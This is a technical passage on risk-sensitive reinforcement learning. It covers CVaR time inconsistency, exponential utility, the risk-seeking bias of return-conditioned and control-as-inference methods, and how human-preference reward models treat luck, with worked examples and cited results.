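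Suppose the agent uses CVaR at level 0.7 and makes its plan before the coin lands. If it plans to decline, the worst 70% of cases are all the heads (50%) and some of the tails (20%), with an average return of 2.9. If it plans to accept, the worst 70% are the losses of 50 (20%) and all the tails (50%), with an average return of −7.1, so the agent should plan to decline.

Once the coin lands heads, the agent applies the same measure to what remains. Declining is worth 0. Accepting is worth 14.3, the average of the worst 70% of the gamble's outcomes, which are all the losses (40%) and half of the wins (30%). The agent would now accept the gamble it had planned to decline, even though the plan already allowed for the coin landing heads.

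This reversal is called time inconsistency. Before the coin lands, every win of 100 is among the best 30% of cases and is ignored. After heads, the payment of 10 is no longer possible, so some of the wins move into the worst 70% and count. The mean never causes such a reversal, because the average over the whole tree is the average of the averages on its branches.

A CVaR agent's objective can be defined in two ways. A one-off criterion applies CVaR once, to the total return measured from the start. A nested criterion applies it at every step, to values that already include the risk of later steps. In the example, the nested criterion gives heads a value of 14.3 and tails a value of 10. Applying CVaR to these two values gives 11.2, so the agent accepts the gamble and has no reason to change its plan later. But the total return of this plan has a CVaR of −7.1, so the agent is consistent but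 has a worse tail.

A nested criterion can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent's total reward is the sum of ten fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 10. At level 0.5, the nested criterion values each flip at 0, and so the whole series at 0. The one-off criterion values the series at 37.7, the average total over the worst half of outcomes. The nested criterion is closer to limiting risk at each decision, so a designer who wants to limit bad totals over a whole episode needs the one-off criterion.

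Many practical agents apply the measure to the remaining return whenever they choose an action, as Théate and Ernst's does. At level 0.7 with all the weight on the tail, their rule accepts the gamble after heads. Théate and Ernst begin with a one-off objective of maximising the mean while limiting the probability that the total falls below some minimum, and they acknowledge that their rule is only approximately equivalent to it.

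### Keeping track of accumulated reward

An agent can stick to the best one-off plan if it remembers how much it has collected. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how in 2011, using another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = the maximum over z of z − (1/τ)E[max(z − G, 0)]

Here G is the total return and z is a target. The expectation is the average shortfall below the target, with returns above the target counted as zero shortfall. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise this average, which is the same as maximising an expected utility of the total return. A search over z then gives the highest CVaR.

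In the coin example, the best target is 10. After heads, declining leaves a shortfall of 10. Accepting leaves a shortfall of 60 with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, or 24 on average. The agent declines, as it planned to, because it still judges the gamble by the target it had before the coin landed.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine this idea with distributional learning. They add a number called the stock to the state. It starts at minus the target, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as the return still to come, so that their sum shows how far the final total will be from the target. When a model of the environment is available, their value-iteration method works as follows:

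1. Start with a guess of the return distribution for every combination of state and stock.
2. For each combination and each action, calculate the distribution of the next reward plus γ times the return from the next combination.
3. Add the current stock to every return in that distribution and calculate the expected utility. Keep the action with the highest result, along with its return distribution.
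4. Repeat with the new distributions in place of the guess.

If an episode lasts at most n steps, n rounds produce an optimal policy. This holds for any expected utility without discounting, but with discounting the utility must rank gambles in the same order after all outcomes are multiplied by γ. For tasks without a time limit, the proof also requires a bound on how steep the utility can be, and the error then shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ.

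CVaR is not an expected utility, so the method maximises it indirectly. It minimises the shortfall for all starting stocks at once, then searches for the stock that gives the highest CVaR. Ordinary reinforcement learning could do the same if the state included the stock and the reward were the change in utility, much as Bowling and colleagues proposed. Some other rules that are not expected utilities do require the distribution, such as one for episodes of limited length under which any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable.

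Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network version, DηN, by adding the stock to the inputs of QR-DQN. They tested it on four-by-four grids, training 30 agents for each test and running each agent for 200 episodes per setting. In one grid, a safe corner gave a reward of 1 and a risky corner gave a reward of 3, but the cells around the risky corner gave −2 half of the time. At low τ the agent went to the safe corner, and as τ rose it chose the risky corner more often. They used the same trained agent for every τ and changed only its starting stock.

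Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is poor at any level of caution. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute these returns to errors in the estimated distributions. The search sometimes picked a target so low that every action seemed certain to meet it. The agent then moved at random, while repeated division by γ pushed the stock further below zero until the target was out of reach.

They also tested the opposite of CVaR, the average over the best fraction τ of returns, in a grid where the agent could only move right or down. Moving right three times gave a reward of 1 at each step, for a discounted total of about 2.99. Each move down the left side gave 1.5 half of the time, so going straight down returned less on average but had a one in eight chance of returning about 4.5. At τ = 0.01 the agent got 4.5 about one time in eight. It got nothing only about 3% of the time, whereas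 an agent that always went down would get nothing 12.5% of the time. This is because once the first move down had given no reward, the agent could no longer get 4.5 and valued all actions equally, so it moved at random and often found a guaranteed reward.

With τ close to 1, the agent should have behaved like an ordinary risk-neutral agent and earned 2.99. It averaged 2.6 ± 0.485, about 13% less. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in choosing the starting stock. The best route is just to move right, so this large loss on a small problem comes from the part of the method that handles risk.

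In the Atari game Pong, researchers gave the agent target scores to reach instead of having it seek the highest score. It came within 0.3 points on average for targets between −4 and 2, but reached only 2.26 when the target was 4. They had to cut episodes from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds because discounting made later points too small to affect the total. They also had to rewrite the stocks in the training data so that the agent learned from a wide range of them.

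### Tracking the risk level instead

Accumulated reward can take any value, so adding it to the state makes the problem much larger. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead. This level always lies between 0 and 1, and it changes as the agent learns which branch of the tree it is on.

In the coin example at level 0.7, the worst 70% of cases under the plan to accept consist of all the tails cases (50%) and the worst of the heads cases (20%). The right level is therefore 20/50 = 0.4 after heads and 50/50 = 1 after tails. At level 0.4 the gamble is worth −50, so the agent would no longer accept it. Weighting the two branches by their share of the worst cases gives the plan's correct CVaR, (0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10)/0.7 = −7.1.

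We can picture an opponent who divides the worst cases among the branches to make the result as low as possible. This method is exact for a fixed plan. Chow and colleagues also used it to find the best plan, by letting the agent choose the best action for each possible level, but Hau and colleagues showed that this step is wrong.

Their counterexample is the coin at level 0.5. Always declining has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of cases are the heads, which return 0. Always accepting has a CVaR of −14, so the best possible value is 0. The step-by-step method gives 4. If the opponent takes all the worst cases from heads, the level there is 1, and the method assumes that the agent accepts the gamble, which averages 40. The opponent therefore takes only 60% of the worst cases from heads, where the gamble is then worth 0, and 40% from tails, which return 10. The result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 ×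 10 = 4. In reality the agent must choose its plan first, and the worst cases depend on that plan.

Using a finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error. Hau and colleagues list at least six papers from 2015 to 2023 whose claims of optimality it undermines, and note that it also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track accumulated reward avoid the error, as does a similar decomposition for value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the worst fraction of returns rather than the average within it.

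*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why the method fails. It proves that the calculated value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values match only if one set of risk levels can both describe the true worst cases and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition, so the method evaluates such policies correctly.

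Godbout and Durand also proved that no repair can make the method produce a single policy optimal for every starting level, which was its main attraction. In a version of the coin example with three actions after heads, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state. Each starting level requires a different action there, but a policy based only on the state and the current level must treat them all the same. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. They describe accumulated-reward methods as having the same restriction, but DηN handled many levels with one network by giving each level its own starting stock.

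### Exponential utility needs no record of the past

Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Marthe and colleagues that, when rewards are not discounted and no record of past rewards is kept, step-by-step methods can optimise only linear and exponential utilities. Exponential utilities work because they turn sums into products: exp(−α(x + y)) = exp(−αx) × exp(−αy). Rewards already collected multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best.

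The same property gives a recursion. Let c(s) be the certainty equivalent of everything from state s onwards, without discounting. If the agent receives r and moves to s′, then r contributes a factor exp(−αr), and the rest contributes exp(−αc(s′)) on average, by the definition of the certainty equivalent. Averaging over r and s′ gives

c(s) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−α(r + c(s′)))]

In the coin example with α = 0.02, the gamble after heads is worth −7.8, so the agent declines it. Before the coin lands, the plan to decline is worth 4.8 and the plan to accept is worth 0.3. The agent makes the same choice at both points, and would at any other α.

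Discounting complicates this. The total is now r plus γ times the later return G′, and exp(−α(r + γG′)) equals exp(−αr) × exp(−(αγ)G′). The agent must therefore evaluate the next state with a risk aversion of αγ instead of α:

c(s, α) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−α(r + γc(s′, αγ)))]

After t steps, the risk aversion is αγᵗ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an agent declines the gamble if it meets it straight away, but would accept the same gamble from the 25th step on, because the gamble then has a smaller effect on the discounted total. The agent therefore needs to keep track of how much time has passed, but not of what it has earned.

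A designer can avoid needing a clock by keeping α constant and using the nested certainty equivalent, which evaluates each gamble at full size before discounting it. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that each update with this rule multiplies the error by at most γ. There is therefore only one solution, and alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it leads to the best policy. The gap between the nested and one-off values disappears as α approaches 0.

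Exponential utility also offers some protection against an inaccurate model. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a standard result that the certainty equivalent is also the solution to a worst-case problem:

c = the minimum over q of E_q[G] + (1/α)KL(q, p)

Here p is the actual distribution of trajectories, q is any alternative, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. An imaginary opponent can make bad trajectories more likely but incurs a penalty for moving away from p. On path R at α = 0.2, the opponent raises the probability of the bad ending from 50% to 97%. The expected return falls to 6.5, the penalty adds 2.9, and the total is the certainty equivalent, 9.3. CVaR has a similar interpretation, in which the opponent incurs no penalty but can multiply a probability by at most 1/τ.

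Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent's performance dropped considerably when the length changed, while the agent with exponential utility handled the change better.

### Estimating an exponential from samples

The recursion requires the logarithm of an average, but a learning agent sees only samples. On path R at α = 0.5, the certainty equivalent is 7.4. An agent that uses one sample at a time gets an estimate of 24 or 6, so its estimates average 15 and the risk aversion vanishes. With two samples per estimate the average is 11.2, and with ten it is 7.5. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of samples and that it makes a risk-averse agent overestimate the value.

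Rare, large losses make the problem much worse. Suppose a gamble returns −20 once in a thousand times and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, its certainty equivalent is −6.3. An agent that estimates this value from a hundred samples will miss the loss about 90% of the time and value the gamble at 0.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithm with a bound that is easier to estimate. The bound uses a second network that learns to predict the next state, and it is exact if this network gives extra probability to the states that matter most for the exponential. In their algorithm, however, the network learns the actual probabilities. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that once it has learned them perfectly, the method becomes ordinary value learning with a reward adjusted according to the next state's entropy H, a measure of how unpredictable that state is.

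The adjustment has the wrong sign for a risk-averse agent. The formula multiplies rewards by −α and then subtracts γH. Dividing by −α to return to ordinary units gives a reward of r + γH/α, so the agent earns a bonus for unpredictability. At α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a state with two equally likely successors earns a bonus of about 69. This bonus makes it hard to attribute the method's results to exponential utility.

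Their procedure for choosing α also limits how cautious the agent can be. They first train a risk-neutral agent, then suggest capping α at the mean of its returns divided by their variance. A risk-neutral agent takes path R, which has a mean of 15 and a variance of 81, so α could be at most about 0.19. The agent switches to the safe path, S, only when α reaches about 0.23, so an agent tuned by this rule would never choose S.

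The experiments tested the method with five random seeds per setting. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid whose shortest route runs beside a cliff. The risk-averse agent kept furthest from the edge and took 17.0 ± 1.63 steps, the risk-neutral one took 15.45 ± 0.74, and the risk-seeking one walked beside the cliff in exactly 15 steps every time. A form of Q-learning for exponential utility showed the same pattern, with 20.5 steps for the risk-averse agent and 15.5 for the risk-seeking one. It lacks the first method's bonus for unpredictability, which could otherwise explain why that method's risk-averse agent took longer and more varied routes. Three methods based on CVaR at level 0.1 took between 14.2 and 16.7 steps and kept no consistent distance from the edge.

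In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the agents controlled insulin while seeing only the patient's current blood glucose. The risk-averse agent kept an adult patient's glucose stable, while a standard risk-neutral algorithm caused a fatal drop.

The last test used a portfolio of ten large US stocks and a fund for the rest of the market. The agents trained on data from 2013 to 2019. The researchers chose between settings using data from 2020 and evaluated the agents on data from 2021 to 2023. They compared their method with DSAC-CVaR, a distributional agent that judges actions by CVaR.

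| Agent | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 0.10 | +46% | −24.9% | −0.86 |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 (chosen on 2020 data) | +22% | −23.1% | 0.06 |
| Exponential, α = 0 | −90% | −129.8% | −0.68 |
| Exponential, α = −0.10 | −50% | −182.2% | −0.64 |
| DSAC-CVaR | +47% | −19.1% | 0.66 |

Falls can exceed 100% because the researchers added up the losses without compounding them. Every risk-averse setting made money and all the others lost at least half their money, but more caution did not steadily reduce the largest fall. The first row is puzzling because a portfolio that gains 46% has a positive average return, so its Sharpe ratio should be positive when the risk-free rate is zero, unless the two figures average over the seeds differently. DSAC-CVaR did better than the chosen exponential agent on all three measures. Jonnalagadda and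 colleagues reply that they wanted to show that a much simpler method, with one adjustable number for risk, could achieve broadly comparable results.

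## Methods that mistake good luck for good choices

Some popular training methods unintentionally make an agent risk-seeking, an effect a designer can also produce on purpose, for example by setting α below zero in an exponential utility. These methods train the agent to repeat its actions from trajectories that ended well. This works in a predictable environment, where the same actions lead to the same ending. But in a random environment, some of those trajectories ended well through luck, so the agent learns to take risks that may turn out badly the next time.

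Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is −8, so a risk-neutral agent takes the sure reward.

### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses actions with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learns from recorded trajectories to predict the action at each step, given the recent history, the current state and the total reward from that step to the end of the recording. After training, a user sets a target return, the network predicts an action to match it, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the network towards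 good trajectories.

The Decision Transformer's performance depends little on the transformer architecture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network, given only the current state and the desired return, matches it on most of a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain what goes wrong in random environments. These networks learn p(a | s, R), the probability that the recorded agent took action a, given the state s and the return R that followed. By Bayes' rule,

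p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) × p(R | s, a)

The first factor is how often the recorded agent took the action, and the second is how often the action led to exactly that return. Neither factor includes the other returns the action could have produced. Suppose the recordings contain the sure reward and the long shot equally often, and a user asks for a return of 10. Only the long shot has ever returned 10, so the network picks it every time and averages −8. It would still pick the long shot if the possible loss were 10,000.

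A modest target reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Paster and colleagues' gambling environment, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Therefore, among the recordings with a return of 1, two thirds contain the sure reward and one third contain this gamble. A network with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could have received 1 every time by choosing the sure reward.

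More data cannot help, because the network would only learn the proportion of one third more precisely. Paster and colleagues prove that, in general, the network can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about the environment's random outcomes, once the earlier states and actions are known. A return does not meet this condition whenever luck affects it. The problem had been easy to miss because the usual benchmarks (simulated robots and Atari games) are almost deterministic.

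### Conditioning on averages

Paster and colleagues correct the problem by changing the return assigned to each recorded trajectory. Their method, ESPER, first sorts the trajectories into clusters. One network assigns the cluster labels, and another uses them to help predict the environment's next state. Training pushes the first network towards labels that help predict the agent's actions but not the next state, so the clusters reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average and trains a Decision Transformer on the revised data. All the long shots, including the winning ones, would have a return of −8, so a target of 1 would select the sure reward.

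The researchers tested the method on the gambling environment and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, and half of the recordings come from a player who uses only that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes a tile worth 128. The table also includes CQL, a method that learns the value of each action. The highest possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

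| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |
| CQL | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| ESPER | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

These are the best results over all targets, with three training runs per method. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its results depend on the training settings and on which clusters it happens to find.

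More recent work often conditions on a learned value instead of the observed return. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a large robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A separate network predicts how well the rest of the task will go, measured by the time remaining until success. An action's advantage is the reward over the next few steps, plus the predicted value after them, minus the predicted value before the action. The robot model learns from both good and bad recordings, with each action labelled "yes" or "no" according to whether its advantage was high enough. When the robot is in use, the label is always set to "yes". On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

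A value estimate averages over later luck, but luck in the next few steps can still affect the label. If the recordings contain the long shot and the sure reward equally often, the average return is −3.5. The long shot's true advantage is −4.5, so with a threshold of zero it should never get a "yes". But if the label comes from a single attempt, a win has an advantage of 13.5 and gets a "yes". One in eleven "yes" labels would then go to the long shot, and an agent that chose it that often would still do far better than one that chose it every time.

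Values also let an agent combine the good first half of one trajectory with the good second half of another, whereas a return-conditioned network may fail if no recording contains the whole path (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Learned values do not help if they are calculated as if the agent controlled luck. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, found this error in an earlier Decision Transformer for games against an opponent. In their example, a safe action pays 8. If the agent takes a risky action and the opponent replies as well as it can, the agent has a 90% chance of being able to collect 5 and a 10% chance of being able to collect 15. The earlier method assumes the opponent's worst reply for the agent but the best luck, so it values the risky action at 15. Averaging over luck gives the correct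 value of 6. With this change, the agent had the highest average worst-case return across five small artificial games.

### When copying successes is safe

Developers of language models often sample many answers, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this method together with the Decision Transformer. If success is simply yes or no, the new policy is

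new probability of a = old probability of a × (success rate after a ÷ overall success rate)

Russo proves that a policy with exactly these probabilities never has a lower success rate than the old one, even in a random environment. The expected value of a yes-or-no reward is its success rate, so lucky successes get no more weight than they should. But the method can be very slow. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy chooses each half the time, the success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

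The network with a target of 1 gambled a third of the time. That was poor compared with the best policy but better than the recorded agent, which gambled two thirds of the time.

Conditioning can make a policy worse if "success" is defined as, for example, a return above some threshold rather than the designer's real objective. In Russo's example, an agent chooses at random among 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One machine reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. Their exact distributions vary, but the table assumes the same typical distribution for all 99.

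| Definition of success | Success rate of the good machine | Success rate of each other machine | New probability of the good machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with probability equal to the payment | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The good machine's probability started at 1%. A threshold of 0.8 separates it from the others more sharply than the average payment does, so the agent improves faster. At 0.99, the unreliable machines succeed more often than the good one, and the policy gets worse. Russo recommends the random definition in the first row as faithful to the average. It keeps the guarantee of improvement for any return scaled to between 0 and 1.

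### Control as inference

Control as inference treats choosing an action as inferring which action the agent probably took, given that everything went well. The standard account is Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each step is either "optimal" or not, and the probability that it is optimal is exp(r), where r is the reward. Rewards must not be positive, because a probability can't exceed 1, but one can ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them.

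Let B(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and let B(s′) be the same probability from the next state onwards. Then

B(s, a) = exp(r) × E[B(s′)]

The expectation is over the possible next states. Writing Q(s, a) for the logarithm of B(s, a) and V(s′) for the logarithm of B(s′) gives

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)]

If there is only one possible next state, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation. If there are several, the best one can dominate the average even when it is unlikely. The second term is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with α = −1, so the agent is strongly risk-seeking.

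In the long-shot example, subtracting 10 from every reward gives 0 for a win, −20 for a loss and −9 for the sure reward. A win is then certain to count as optimal, while the chance is about two in a billion for a loss and one in 8,100 for the sure reward. The long shot's overall chance of counting as optimal is therefore 0.1, about 810 times the sure reward's. Taking logarithms and adding the 10 back gives scores of 7.7 for the long shot and 1 for the sure reward. An agent that initially favoured neither would take the long shot 99.9% of the time.

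Levine attributes this optimism to conditioning on success, which changes the environment's probabilities as well as the agent's. Given that everything went well, the chance that the long shot won rises from 10% to almost 100%. The score of 7.7 is the prize of 10 minus a penalty of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, for changing that probability, even though the agent cannot actually change it.

A temperature β controls the strength of the effect. The method divides rewards by β before taking exponentials, and multiplies the resulting scores by β. The long shot scores highest at temperatures below about 4. Its score approaches its average reward, −8, at very high temperatures, and its best outcome, 10, at very low temperatures.

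Diffusion planners, which generate an entire sequence of future states and actions at once, can also mistake good luck for good choices. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes their objective as sampling each trajectory in proportion to its ordinary probability times its probability of being optimal.

The guidance described in this 2025 review favours lucky states as well as good actions when the environment is random, so the planner can choose a plan that depends on luck.

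### Keeping the environment's probabilities fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the agent change only its own action probabilities. Among all the trajectory distributions that a policy can really produce, the agent looks for the one closest to the distribution given success. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with one from a restricted set. The new equation is

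Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

The method now takes a plain average over the environment's random outcomes, so the long shot scores −8. The agent still takes a soft maximum over its own actions, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). It maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, put both versions into one formula. It has one penalty for moving the policy away from a reference policy and another for moving the environment's probabilities away from the true ones. The imagined change to the environment can help the agent or hurt it. With both penalty weights at 1 and a reference policy that picks either option equally often, the results are:

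| Environment's probabilities | Score of the long shot | Score of the sure reward | Chance of taking the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can shift in the agent's favour | 7.7 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Fixed | −8 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Can shift against the agent | −9.9 | 1 | 0.002% |

The optimistic version is attractive in practice because, as Bhole and colleagues show, the Bellman equation becomes linear when the two weights are equal, and the agent can solve it by sampling from the reference behaviour. They also recount that repeatedly training a policy to imitate trajectories drawn from the distribution given success leads to risk-seeking control, whereas minimising the divergence in the opposite direction leads to optimising the ordinary average.

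The optimistic version also takes far more samples to learn. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. The safe action leads to a reward of 0.25 at every later step. The risky action has a one in 22,000 chance of leading to a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise leads to nothing. With a discount factor of 0.975 and a temperature of 2, the optimistic version values the risky action at 19.0 and the safe one at 9.75. With fixed probabilities, the risky action is worth 0.002. An agent that has never seen the risky action succeed cannot tell that its optimistic value is so high. In Liu's simulations, the optimistic estimates stayed far from the truth until the number of samples per action was around one over the probability of success. With fixed probabilities, the error in the policy was below 0.1 after eight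 samples.

### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Language-model training often maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to 2000s work on control problems, which researchers adapted to language models from 2019. Liu describes it as variational inference in the same framework.

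For a single answer to a fixed prompt, the optimistic and variational versions agree because the only randomness is the model's own sampling. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer worth 10 with probability 0.1 and a bad one worth −10 otherwise. At β = 1, the best trained model almost always gives the good answer. Its reward is 10 and its penalty is 2.3, for a total of 7.7. The same score was wrong for the long shot, but it is correct here because training can raise the probability of the good answer.

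The versions come apart when the model uses a tool that may fail, talks to a user or acts on a changing website. If the penalty compares two models in the same environment, the environment's factors in the probability of a trajectory cancel:

log [p(trajectory) ÷ p_ref(trajectory)] = Σ log [π(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s)]

Here π is the trained model's policy and π_ref is the reference model's, which can be a language model's usual behaviour. Training that samples from the real environment and maximises the average reward minus this penalty is therefore the variational version, and it does not favour long shots. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses an objective of this form, and its penalty applies only to the agent's choice of actions.

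The optimism can return if developers replace this training with imitation. For a single answer, they can sample from the reference model, weight each answer by exp(reward/β) and fine-tune on the weighted answers. This leads to the same optimal model. If they do this with whole trajectories from a random environment, lucky trajectories also get more weight. At β = 1, the rare wins of the long shot would outweigh the sure rewards by 810 to 1. To avoid this, developers can weight each action by an estimate of its average outcome instead of the outcome that followed. Even then, the agent can learn to gamble if the rewards themselves include credit for luck, as they may when human raters judge a decision by how it turned out.

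## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Whether a learned reward gives credit for luck depends on how people compare trajectories and on the formula that turns their choices into scores. Raters usually watch two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and say which they prefer. The standard formula for predicting their choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of A's rewards − sum of B's rewards)

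Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. If the sums are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's sum is higher by 1, the probability of picking A rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%.

The network learns rewards only from people's choices. Its rewards start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to raise the probability that the formula gives to those choices. If raters prefer A to B 95% of the time, A's fitted sum will exceed B's by about 3. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much they care.

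The formula suits raters who weigh every moment equally and let a gain at one step cancel an equal loss at another. It ignores what might happen after the segment ends and what could have happened instead. Suppose a rater compares path S, with rewards of 3, 3 and 3, to path R, with rewards of 6, 6 and then either 12 or −6. S totals 9. If R ends badly, it totals 6, and the rater picks S 95% of the time. If R ends well, it totals 24, and the rater almost always picks R. The probabilities of the two endings don't affect either choice.

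### Judging the outcome or the decision

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge decisions instead. Their measure, regret, adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent always acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a. The best action has a regret of 0. The prediction becomes

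P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Q* is an average over luck, so the way a gamble turns out does not change its regret. In an example from the paper, an agent can take a sure 0 or accept an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should accept it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. The two formulas give these probabilities that a rater prefers the gamble to the sure 0:

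| Prize | Result of the gamble | Summed rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Won | almost 100% | 62% |
| 11 | Lost | almost 0% | 62% |
| 9 | Won | almost 100% | 38% |
| 9 | Lost | almost 0% | 38% |

Raters who judge by summed rewards make practically the same choices at both prizes, so their choices reveal almost nothing about whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that if the choices contain no randomness, even unlimited data cannot determine whether it should.

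When segments are compared by their summed rewards, adding the same constant to every step's reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can reverse the agent's goal. For example, an agent that loses 1 at every step learns to finish quickly, but adding 2 to each step's reward makes it gain 1 per step, so it learns to avoid finishing.

To find out which formula describes people better, the researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep and lost a small amount with each move. Participants then compared pairs of short drives. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for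 summed rewards and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%, so even regret left most of the variation unexplained. Rewards fitted with regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when data were scarce, though both formulas did well with plenty of data.

This task involved no chance, so the experiment could not show whether people forgive bad luck. Without chance, regret is the drop in the best total the van can still achieve. The result therefore shows that people consider both what the van has earned so far and where the drive leaves it.

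*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates these two possibilities. It defines the change in expected return as the rewards in the segment, plus V* at the segment's end, minus V* at its start. This measure does count luck. In the example with a prize of 11, it is 10.5 for a win and −10.5 for a loss.

Another experiment added chance to the delivery task, with tunnels that moved the van to a random other tunnel. Three groups of ten people compared drives. The first group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second which path reflected better decision-making, and the third which path they would prefer to start with. The second question was meant to make people judge by regret, and the third by change in expected return. Both moved answers in the intended direction, but the effects were small and not statistically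 significant. The third question also moved answers towards regret, and that unintended effect was significant. With so few people, the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat luck by default. Results were much clearer in an earlier experiment without chance, where displaying each drive's score or its regret moved people's choices towards whichever measure they saw.

Both regret and change in expected return require raters to know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this requirement. Their score, the bootstrapped return, is the sum of the rewards plus the future return the rater expects from the final state, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose a robot on a grid should reach a treasure on the right, and a rater mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The rater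 will approve of moves to the left. A learner that assumes the rater understands the grid will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding, while a learner that fits the reward and the rater's expectations separately can attribute the approval to the mistaken belief.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation recovers the right goal, but one of their axioms is that people rank gambles over whole trajectories by expected total reward. The theorem therefore assumes that people are risk-neutral in that reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score to model choices.

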